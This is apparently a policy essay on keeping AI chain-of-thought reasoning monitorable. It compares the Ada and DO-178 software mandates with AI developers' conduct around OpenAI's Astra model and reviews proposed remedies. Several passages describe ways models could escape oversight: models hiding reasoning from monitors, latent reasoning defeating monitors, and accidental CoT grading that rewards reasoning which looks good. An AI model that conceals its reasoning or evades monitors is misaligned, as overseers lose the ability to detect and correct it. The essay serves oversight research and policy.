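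Hiding reasoning from customers can help keep it legible to the developer. OpenAI made this argument in 2024, and the industry has since adopted it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on chain-of-thought monitorability does not recommend public disclosure, because it could pressure developers to "sanitize" their models' reasoning.

The argument is partly right, but showing raw reasoning doesn't force a developer to train the model to change it. The developer could publish the text with a warning and accept some bad publicity. It could also filter out passwords and dangerous instructions after the model had finished, without changing the model's training. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a second model writes summaries for users.

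Secrecy also doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid shaping the reasoning in training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that some of its automated graders could see the chains of thought of models in training. Those graders influenced the models' rewards, so they could have taught the models to make their reasoning look better. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Customers who saw only summaries of the reasoning could not have noticed the problem.

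### What outsiders lose

When developers hide a model's reasoning, customers can't see where an answer went wrong. If a model misreads a clause in a contract but reasons correctly from there, a lawyer who can read the full reasoning can find the misreading and correct the prompt. A summary may skip that step. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summarising can obscure key logical steps and even introduce statements that the reasoning did not contain. Such additions could lead the lawyer to look for a mistake the model never made.

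When developers hide how their systems reason, researchers cannot make comparisons like Young's, which covered only open-weight models. For closed models, the public mostly has to rely on each developer's own reports, based on tests the developer chose.

Most of these losses fall on people outside the company, since its own engineers can still find faults. The company therefore loses little by hiding how its systems reason, and will likely keep doing so even if this slows copiers only slightly.

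### Whether access for auditors would be enough

Auditors could recover some of this loss without giving rivals much to copy, because checking a model can take far less text than distilling it. Suppose one chain of thought in a hundred shows the model doing something that the chain's summary conceals. An auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen chains has a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. By comparison, Anthropic accuses its rivals of collecting 16 million exchanges, and the Shanghai researchers used about 5,000 answers. An auditor would also be under contract not to train on anything.

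If the concealment happened only once in 100,000 responses, the auditor would need about 300,000 reasoning chains to have the same chance of finding it, and would have to use AI to read them. OpenAI's outside investigators had only about 1,300 transcripts, but many were so long that the investigators had to use AI to read them.

The auditor must also choose the sample. So far, outsiders have mostly seen what developers invited them to see. OpenAI invited the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the accidental grading and offered to review similar documents from other companies, but a company with worse news could decline. An audit would be more convincing if the auditor could draw samples at any time, see how the developer had trained the chain of thought, and publish the results without permission.

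Even without a mandate, developers might let a vetted auditor examine how their systems reason if large customers demanded it or rivals accepted the same terms. They have less reason to fear copying by an auditor than by the public, and a good report could help sales. However, the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

An audit also reveals little about any particular answer. A bank that refused a loan on a model's advice needs the model's reasoning in that case, not just an auditor's finding that its reasoning is usually faithful. Developers could release the raw reasoning for individual disputed decisions, perhaps after removing other people's private data. A few hundred such releases a year would be of little use to a rival.

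## What happened when governments required readable and traceable software

From 1987 to 1997, the US Defense Department required most of its new software to be written in Ada, a language designed to make programs easy to read, but many projects ignored the rule. Since the 1980s, aviation authorities have expected manufacturers to show which requirement each part of an aircraft's software serves and which test checks it, and manufacturers can't sell an airliner without doing so.

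### A language for the next reader

In the 1970s, the Defense Department's software used at least 450 programming languages and dialects by a popular estimate, though nobody made a thorough count, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997). Often only the company that had written a system could maintain it, so the department couldn't give the work to another company. Between 1968 and 1973, the total cost of the department's computer systems rose by 51% even though hardware was getting much cheaper.

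The department decided to have one language for the software inside its weapons. The winning design came from a French team led by Jean Ichbiah, which put ease of reading ahead of ease of writing. Ada makes programmers state what values a variable can hold, for example:

`type Percent is range 0 .. 100;`

Anyone who reads this line years later knows that a Percent is never 102. If the program tries to store 102, it reports an error.

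Ada also splits each component into a specification, which lists what the component offers to the rest of the program, and a body, which implements it. Zeigler (1995), in *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada*, studied a company that wrote its products in both Ada and C, a terser language popular with commercial programmers. Its programmers wrote 483 lines of comments per 1,000 lines of code in Ada specifications, but only 186 in the nearest C equivalent. Nothing forced them to write more comments in Ada, and Zeigler thinks they did so because colleagues used the specifications to understand the program.

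This was mainly legibility for the customer. The department wanted code that a second contractor could take over from the first.

### The requirement and the waivers

The US Department of Defense required Ada for new mission-critical systems in 1983 and for most other software in 1987. A project could use another approved language if that would cost less over the system's life and a very senior official granted a waiver. Congress thought too many projects were still avoiding Ada, so it put the rule into law. From June 1991, all the department's software had to be in Ada "where cost effective", unless an official granted an exemption. GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Army, Navy and Air Force still had different rules about when a project needed a waiver.

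Few projects requested waivers from the Pentagon's requirement to use Ada. The National Research Council heard that the three services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, even though most requests succeeded. In 1994, Ada accounted for 33% of the mission-critical code written in conventional high-level languages. C accounted for 22%, though it had never been on the approved list. Some of that code was older than the rule, but the council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process. Managers feared that a request would reflect badly on them, so some skipped it and others used Ada where it was a poor choice. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) noted that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who went without a waiver.

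Ada also failed to spread much beyond defence. Early compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive. By 1996, only 285 of more than 2,300 colleges surveyed taught the language, and it made up less than 3% of the programming languages and tools named in job advertisements in two big newspapers. C and C++ each made up over 23%. Programmers therefore had a career reason to learn other languages, even if they thought Ada was the best one for missile software.

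In its 1997 report, the National Research Council advised the Department of Defense to keep requiring Ada for weapons and similar systems, but to drop the requirement for other software, such as payroll. It also told the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and community, or abandon the requirement entirely. The committee that wrote the report included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products.

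Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense who had asked for the review, went further than it recommended. His memo *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (1997) ended the Ada requirement entirely and told managers to choose a language by weighing lifetime cost, risk and how well systems would work together. The next year, the Defense Department decided to close its Ada office, which cost about $4 million a year, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998).

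### Whether Ada programs were better

The National Research Council collected the available comparisons, including two by the consultants Donald Reifer and Capers Jones. Defects are per 1,000 lines of code, except in the last row, where both measures are per function point, a unit for measuring how much the software does.

| Study and software | Cost, Ada | Cost, C | Defects, Ada | Defects, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
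| Zeigler: programming tools | $6.62 | $10.52 | 0.096 | 0.676 |
| Reifer: software inside weapons | $150 | $175 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reifer: military information systems | $30 | $25 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Jones: telecommunications | $1,760 | $2,966 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Zeigler's comparison is the most careful, because nearly all of the 62 programmers worked in both languages on the same products. Ada code took about 16% more lines per feature. Adjusting for this, the council calculated that C cost 1.37 times as much as Ada and had 5.9 times as many defects. But Zeigler worked for Rational, which sold Ada tools, and Rational's staff knew Ada unusually well. The company had also started writing C three years before Ada, so customers had longer to find faults in some of the C code.

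The other figures are harder to trust. Reifer had once run the Defense Department's Ada office, and neither his data nor that of Jones, the other consultant, was public. Jones's figures showed lower costs and fewer defects for C++ than for Ada. Boeing, which used Ada and C on its 777 airliner, found no correlation between a system's language and its number of problems.

The council thought the evidence favoured Ada for weapons software, but cautioned in an appendix against drawing strong conclusions. So the department had required a readable language for ten years without collecting the data needed to tell whether the requirement was worthwhile.

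### Where Ada survived without the rule

The repeal works as a natural experiment in who would keep using Ada once nobody had to. The Defense Department turned increasingly to C and C++. One estimate put annual sales of Ada compilers and tools at $200 million in 1996. Wolfe's *There's Still Some Life Left in Ada* quotes another that put them at $47.7 million in 2001. The two estimates may not cover the same products, so the true fall could be smaller. Smith's *What About Ada?* (2003) described a niche language with a bleak future, used mostly in defence and a few civilian fields such as commercial aviation and medical instruments.

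Ada kept its niche in aviation and defense. Route Fifty's *The return of Ada* (2008) reported that Boeing's 777 and 787 used Ada, and that about half of the 1.2 million lines of code in a new American air traffic control system were written in it. Britain was building its own air traffic control software in SPARK, a version of Ada that lets tools check a program for certain errors before it runs. The Defense Department still accounted for about half the sales of AdaCore, a leading seller of Ada tools.

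The Pentagon's ten-year rule created a demand for Ada that outlasted it, partly because the department had over 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons and no cheap way to translate them. Boeing's 1985 choice of Ada for its airliners is better evidence of real preference, because the rule didn't cover them and Boeing listed understandability among its criteria. But aviation authorities require extensive proof that software works, which gives a language that makes proof easier an advantage it wouldn't have in an unregulated market.

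The chipmaker NVIDIA is a cleaner case, because it had no old Ada code to maintain. It uses Ada and SPARK in some of its firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. NVIDIA's *Maximum Security Vision* cites a consultancy's estimate that such languages can cut cost and time by nearly 40% through better checking. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* attributes NVIDIA's choice to growing security risks and the importance of security to its brand. Both documents are promotional, but NVIDIA evidently thought the benefits worth paying for. In June 2025, AdaCore and NVIDIA announced a free guide to using the languages in cars (Cox, 2025, *AdaCore and NVIDIA Bring Ada, SPARK Languages to Autonomous Vehicle Development*).

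After the repeal, the users who kept the mandated language were mostly organisations for which a software failure would be extremely expensive. In the earlier model, these are the users whose benefit, b, exceeds their cost, c. Everyone else moved to languages that were cheaper to staff. Those languages are also readable, though less so, and most programmers already used them without a mandate. An AI developer that moved to latent reasoning would give up far more readability than these users did.

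### One requirement on its way through an aircraft

DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, doesn't specify a programming language. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published the first version in 1982 and the current one, DO-178C, in 2011. The law requires manufacturers to prove that an aircraft is safe, and American and European authorities accept DO-178C as a way to do this for software. A manufacturer may propose another method, but few do, so the standard works much like a mandate.

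The amount of evidence depends on what could happen if the software failed:

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition's separate effect |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

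Take a simplified requirement for thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing and could destroy it in the air:

1. The requirement is that the reversers open only if the pilot selects them and at least one main wheel is on the ground.
2. The design turns this into detailed requirements, such as which sensors to read and how often.
3. A programmer writes the code, which in Ada might include `if Reverse_Selected and (Left_On_Ground or Right_On_Ground) then`.
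4. A tester writes tests from the requirement, without copying the logic of the code.

The manufacturer records links between all four steps. An inspector can trace a requirement to its code, or trace code back to the reason it is there. The manufacturer must remove or justify any line that serves no requirement.

Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or" between the two wheels. One test with all three conditions true and another with all three false would run the decision both ways, which is enough for Level B. The faulty program would pass both. Level A requires tests in which each condition changes the result by itself:

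| Test | Reverse selected | Left wheel down | Right wheel down | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay closed |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay closed |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Open |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pilot's choice, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheel. The faulty program would fail tests 1 and 4. This method needs at least one more test than there are conditions. A decision with ten conditions therefore needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

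Companies rarely publish what compliance costs, and many of the available estimates come from consultants and toolmakers who sell help with it. Costs continue after certification because a manufacturer that changes a single line of code may have to review the linked requirements and repeat the tests, which discourages improvements as well as mistakes.

The safety record is excellent. Specialists often point out that no fatal airliner crash is known to have happened because software departed from its requirements. But airliners also have backup systems, trained crews and thorough accident investigations, so it is hard to tell how much traceability contributed. British defence analysts still found faults in the software of the C-130J military transport after it had gone through the previous version of DO-178, and the Level A programs did not have noticeably fewer faults than the Level B ones.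 That casts some doubt on the value of the most expensive tests, though the analysts may have found kinds of faults that those tests don't target.

### A traced program with the wrong requirement

Traceability shows that a program does what its requirements specify, but the requirements may be wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

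MCAS worked as Boeing had specified. An inspector could have traced every requirement to its code and tests without finding a fault. The mistakes came earlier, when Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS failure, and therefore rated such a failure as less than catastrophic. Boeing later changed the requirements so that MCAS compares readings from both sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event.

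Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the people flying the aircraft didn't know it existed. The mandate had made the software legible only to Boeing's engineers, who could read it, and to regulators, who could ask to see the evidence.

### What replaces tracing for a neural network

Line-by-line traceability fails when a manufacturer trains software instead of writing it. Suppose a network finds the runway in a camera image. The code that runs it is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds numbers, so processing a single photograph can execute every statement. The tests would satisfy the rule for Level C but show almost nothing about whether the network can find a runway in fog. Its behaviour depends on perhaps 10 million weights, all of which may change with retraining, and nobody can link any one of them to a phrase in the requirement.

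The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its alternative "learning assurance". It set out the idea in a series of concept papers, the latest in 2024, and proposed formal guidance in November 2025. For the runway network, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the network has to work, such as daylight approaches from up to 5 kilometres away.
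2. It shows that the training and test data cover those conditions, including rare ones such as snow on the runway.
3. It tests the trained network on data kept apart from training.
4. It tests again after converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change the results.
5. It monitors the network in service.

The links now run from requirements to data and tests, but not to the weights. EASA also wants explanations suited to whoever needs them, such as a pilot or an accident investigator, but after-the-fact tools can provide these. The American regulator's 2024 roadmap likewise favours starting with lower-risk uses, and treats networks that stop learning before they enter service separately from those that keep learning. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aviation.

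Testing alone can't support the strongest safety claims. Regulators expect catastrophic failures less than about once in a billion flight hours, and a manufacturer would need some 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting that standard. So a designer might pair a neural network that locates the runway with a conventional program that rejects its answer if it doesn't match satellite navigation. The manufacturer can trace that program line by line, even though the network is opaque. Requiring a similar readable safeguard could work for AI outside aviation wherever a simple program can recognise a dangerous output.

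### What the EU's AI Act requires of design

The European Union's AI Act will apply to many more products, but its design requirements are looser. The uses it classes as high-risk include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act mostly leaves aircraft to the aviation authorities.

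A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the companies that supply and use it must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Its design must be transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output, and it must come with instructions that describe its accuracy and limits. A person must be able to oversee it. Someone refused a loan can ask the lender to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

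The logging duty does mandate traceability, because a supplier can't lawfully sell a system for these uses unless it keeps logs. But a log can consist of only inputs, outputs and times. These duties don't require a bank to choose a points table over a neural network with an explanation tool attached, or a developer to keep a model's reasoning in text. Whether a system is "transparent enough" is also hard to check without technical standards, and delays in writing them were a main reason for the postponement.

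### Why the aviation rule lasted

The Ada rule was easier to check than DO-178, since anyone can tell within minutes whether a program is in Ada, but no one had both the will and the power to enforce it. The Defense Department dominated the software market when it commissioned Ada. By the 1990s, commercial buyers were far more important, and much of the software the department wanted already existed in other languages. An aviation authority, by contrast, can keep an aircraft from flying, and the manufacturer has no other market for it.

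Enforcement also determines whether all competitors bear the cost of compliance. All makers of large airliners have to produce similar evidence, and authorities in different countries cooperate closely on each other's certificates, so no manufacturer can undercut the rest by skipping the tests. Under the Ada rule, a contractor that quietly used C could save money on training and tools while a rival that complied paid for both.

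In the earlier example of five firms, a rule binding all five would leave only firm A worse off. If A could ignore the rule without penalty, B would have a reason to ignore it too, and the rest would follow. A mandate for legible AI would face the same problem if it bound developers in one country while their competitors elsewhere sold opaque models to the same customers.

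## How rival AI developers have treated readable reasoning since 2025

No law requires AI developers to keep their models' reasoning in readable text, so their conduct since 2025 is the most direct evidence of what rivals do without a mandate. They have publicly agreed that readable reasoning is worth keeping, but it has still become less reliable, only partly because developers chose to give it up.

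### What the developers agreed to

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published a paper on monitoring chains of thought. Hashim recalls that it called readable reasoning a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity for safety and urged developers to study how to preserve it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the paper also asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results, and that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki co-wrote it.

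The paper's first author, Tomek Korbak, explained in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, how developers could accidentally lose readable reasoning. Heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Developers may also train the reasoning to look nice, or change it indirectly while training something else.

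In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended four norms for the industry:

1. Develop tests of monitorability, publish them, and report each model's results where appropriate.
2. All else equal, don't train chains of thought to "look nice".
3. All else equal, prefer architectures that have to write out long reasoning, until interpretability tools offer similar insight.
4. Use monitorability scores to guide decisions about algorithms, data and architecture.

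An example of the fourth would be a developer rejecting a change that made its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

These norms barely constrain a firm under competitive pressure. "All else equal" excludes the most important case, in which an opaque design is cheaper or better. The Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations, and it sets no minimum score and no penalty. A developer that could save a lot of money by using latent reasoning could do so without clearly breaking any of the four norms.

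Developers have followed the first norm in part. In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets from its own monitorability tests, along with code for scoring them (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). But when Davies and Bearman checked the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against four indicators they had proposed, none of the three companies covered all four. The indicators are whether the chain of thought reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how much misbehaviour the monitor detects, and how much the chain of thought helps the monitor.

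### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, which lets a small, cheap model do more computation before it writes anything.

Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, who had just helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because rivals would probably copy the technique and take it further. That would start the tipping process in the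 five-firm example, with OpenAI as firm A.

Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique so that the model's reasoning would stay legible.

If Pachocki's figure is right, the change in depth was modest. Google's largest and smallest Gemma 3 models, which have ordinary designs, differ more in depth by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure. But Pachocki didn't explain how OpenAI had measured depth, and when Hashim asked for more detail, the company referred him back to the same post. The next model could also be deeper. *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts* reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra would be much harder to monitor,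 but warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence enormously.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and published its own test results the same day. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In March, OpenAI had found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, and had called this good news for monitoring.

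OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the worrying results came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However, this drop is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the monitor has become worse at spotting bad behaviour.

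It is hard to tell how much of the decline came from recurrent depth. Pachocki had predicted that monitoring would get harder for reasons that did not depend on the architecture. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, gives three:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
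- Models are getting better at thinking about and changing their own reasoning.
- Better initial training lets them do more without writing anything down.

Pachocki concludes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

### Losing legibility without choosing to

OpenAI's study of 10 November measured two things across a model's development that should affect monitorability, but didn't test monitorability directly. The first was how well a model can solve problems without a chain of thought, since a model that can do a hard task that way doesn't need to reveal its plan. The second was controllability, or how well a model can change its chain of thought when told to, for example by avoiding certain words.

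Models became better at reasoning without writing as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability.

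This last result complicates OpenAI's encouraging finding from March that, although larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, further training after the initial stage quickly reduced this control. By November, the company was warning that such training can increase it. A developer therefore can't assume that a training method that keeps reasoning readable in one generation of models will do so in the next.

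Both measures are imperfect, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can disguise its reasoning may not do so. But they gave consistent results, and OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

Outside evidence supports this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, predicted in May 2026 that AI oversight would get harder without effective intervention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which AISI published on 2 December, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

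OpenAI's study suggests that legibility can collapse without any firm deciding to abandon it, as one firm did in the five-firm example. Every developer tries to lower its model's perplexity, because a model that predicts text better is a better product. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) makes this point and asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

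A promise to avoid latent reasoning would therefore not be enough to preserve monitorability. Even if a developer kept an ordinary transformer and never trained its chain of thought to look nice, that text could become less informative with each model. Only the fourth of the Forum's norms would call for a response. Unless researchers find a way to restore monitorability with little loss of capability, responding would mean giving up part of the improvement that customers pay for.

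### What held OpenAI back

If OpenAI did limit recurrent depth, it gave up some efficiency voluntarily. It had at least four possible reasons.

OpenAI's most commercial reason to keep reasoning readable is that it needs to monitor its own models. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not comply with its new monitoring and security rules, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold up AI progress. If he is right, an efficient model that OpenAI can't monitor might be worth less to it than a slower one it can safely release.

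This is a market force, since it is part of b, the firm's own benefit from legibility. But it supports only developer legibility, and it could disappear. OpenAI is also working on monitors that read a model's internal numbers, and if these work well enough, the company will need readable text less.

Staff may have mattered too. Some of OpenAI's senior researchers care about monitoring, and Pachocki had put his name to the joint paper. AI developers compete fiercely for researchers, so a company that ignored their concerns might lose some to a rival. Employees can also talk to journalists, and The Information's account relied on an anonymous source who knew how OpenAI had developed Astra. Competition for staff is a form of market pressure, although many researchers own shares in their employers and gain when a cheaper design succeeds.

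Reputation is harder to classify, because it affects a firm's profits only if customers, investors or recruits act on it. The critics in Hashim's and Kahn's articles were safety researchers and policy specialists, while the businesses in Kahn's article complained about cost, which recurrent depth helps to reduce. So the customer pressure visible in this episode favoured the more opaque design.

Outside scrutiny comes from journalists and non-profit researchers, who are private, and from AISI, a government body. OpenAI also knew that governments were considering new rules, and the prospect of a mandate can influence a firm long before one exists. These pressures may have persuaded OpenAI to use recurrent depth cautiously and to publish bad news about its own product, but they didn't prevent it from releasing a model that was substantially harder to monitor.

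### Anthropic, Google and the open-weight developers

Anthropic and Google helped found the Frontier Model Forum, and their researchers contributed to the joint paper. Google DeepMind developed opaque serial depth, the measure of unwritten computation. Anthropic has published perplexity scores for its base models, and draganover observes that Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. None of these steps commits Anthropic or Google to turning down a profitable opaque design.

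Avoiding direct training on the chain of thought has proved difficult even for developers that try. OpenAI and Anthropic both graded it by accident. Redwood Research's reviewer found that the evidence from OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern its mistake would otherwise have caused. That is a good outcome for a voluntary norm, but it depended on OpenAI reporting its own error and inviting someone to check its analysis.

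The leading Chinese developers of open-weight models don't belong to the Forum, but several of them reveal more than its members do. When OpenAI tested monitorability in late 2025, it could read the full reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, as well as Anthropic's older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Chinese developers might switch to latent reasoning if it attracted more users. But anyone can examine the architecture of an open-weight model, so outsiders would notice the change when the developer released the weights, without needing a leak as they did with Astra.

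### Comparing the remedies

Redwood Research proposes making such leaks unnecessary by having AI companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, with an outside evaluator confirming the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Including prototypes matters because a company can drop a design more easily before it has built a product around it.

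The evaluator could interview employees instead of examining the architecture, and employees would have a way to tell it if the company's figures were false. To protect trade secrets further, a company could state its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a known open-weight model. Redwood also wants companies to test about twice a year whether their models can hide their reasoning, let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments, and publish how they intend to trade off performance against monitorability.

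These reports would make it harder for developers to build opaque models in secret, though they would not stop anyone from building one. This would help developers that are willing to hold back as long as their rivals do. The reports would also address part of the problem that OpenAI's November study describes. Redwood suggests measuring whether a new method improves what a model can do without written reasoning by more than the model's overall progress would predict.

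*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes matching the remedy to the size of the monitorability tax, which is what a developer gives up by preserving monitorability. The paper compares this tax with what society gains. If the tax is small, companies could agree to accept it. If it is larger, a government could require monitorability by law, or refuse to buy models without it. If companies could escape such a law by moving abroad, or would lose too much to foreign rivals, countries would need an agreement with one another.

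Nobody knows how much efficiency developers will give up by keeping reasoning readable. The IAPS team informally asked technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient latent reasoning would eventually be. The median answer was ten times, but answers varied hugely. One team member guesses that coordination would probably fail if the gain were more than about threefold. If computing prices halve every year, a threefold efficiency gap puts a readable model about 19 months behind, which could leave it behind even free open-weight models.

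Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are already expected to send reports on their most advanced models to the EU's AI Office. Constantin argues that this turns the reporting requested in the joint paper into a filing with a named recipient. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act, so the reports are close to mandatory disclosure. The code doesn't require companies to make their designs readable or to publish the full reports, so European officials could learn that a model had become less monitorable before its customers did.

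Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Each company will hire its own auditor, and the standards that will determine whether auditors consider readable reasoning don't exist yet.

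Pachocki's essay goes further than any of this, calling for "widely mandated safety bars" that developers would have to meet before scaling their models further. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the bars are in place. OpenAI would benefit if its rivals also had to slow down, but the proposal would bind OpenAI too. It is also telling that the chief scientist of a leading developer does not expect competition alone to produce enough monitoring.

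| Remedy | Who checks | Could it stop an opaque design? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's norms | The developer | No |
| Redwood's reports | Outside evaluators | No, but rivals would know about it |
| Voluntary agreement (IAPS) | Whoever the companies appoint | Only while the tax is small |
| EU code's reports | The AI Office | Not directly |
| White House Accord | Auditors the companies hire | Unclear until the standards appear |
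| Mandated safety bars (Pachocki) | Auditors, governments or international bodies | Yes, if they cover monitorability |

### Whether readable reasoning is too fragile for policy

A sceptic could accept all of OpenAI's findings and conclude that governments should not regulate chains of thought. If ordinary progress makes the text less informative, a law preserving it might be protecting something of little value within a few years. Regulators might also mistake readable text for real oversight. OpenAI took Astra's results as a reason to develop ways of checking models without reading their reasoning.

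Preserving readable reasoning only briefly could make things worse. Suppose all developers agreed to avoid latent reasoning, and the agreement then collapsed. If latent reasoning were ten times as efficient, developers would suddenly gain the equivalent of more than three years of falling computing prices. AIs might then suddenly become more capable just as overseers lost their main way of monitoring them. One IAPS author takes this risk seriously but still leans towards trying to preserve readable reasoning.

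One reply is that the decline may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its final output. Suppose a model approves a loan because of the applicant's postcode. Reasoning that mentions the postcode helps a reader predict the approval, so it would earn more reward than general remarks about creditworthiness. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one.

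Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, each by a different method. Monitorability improved in all three, and also in models that had not been altered this way. These were research models, and it is uncertain whether the method would keep up with the changes OpenAI found in much larger ones. If it did, and cost little, competition would threaten developer legibility much less.

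Readable reasoning can also be worth protecting even if it won't last, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Google came to light in 2026. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI must not be improved in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. A few more years of readable reasoning would give researchers time to develop a replacement while they could still compare its results with the text.

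A policy could require developers to show that they can detect serious misbehaviour, but let them choose whether to use readable chains of thought, probes or another method. Pachocki's safety bars would work roughly like this, because they tie further scaling to confidence in safety. Such a rule would still be useful after chains of thought stopped being informative, but it might not preserve legible design, because a developer could meet it with an opaque model and good probes.
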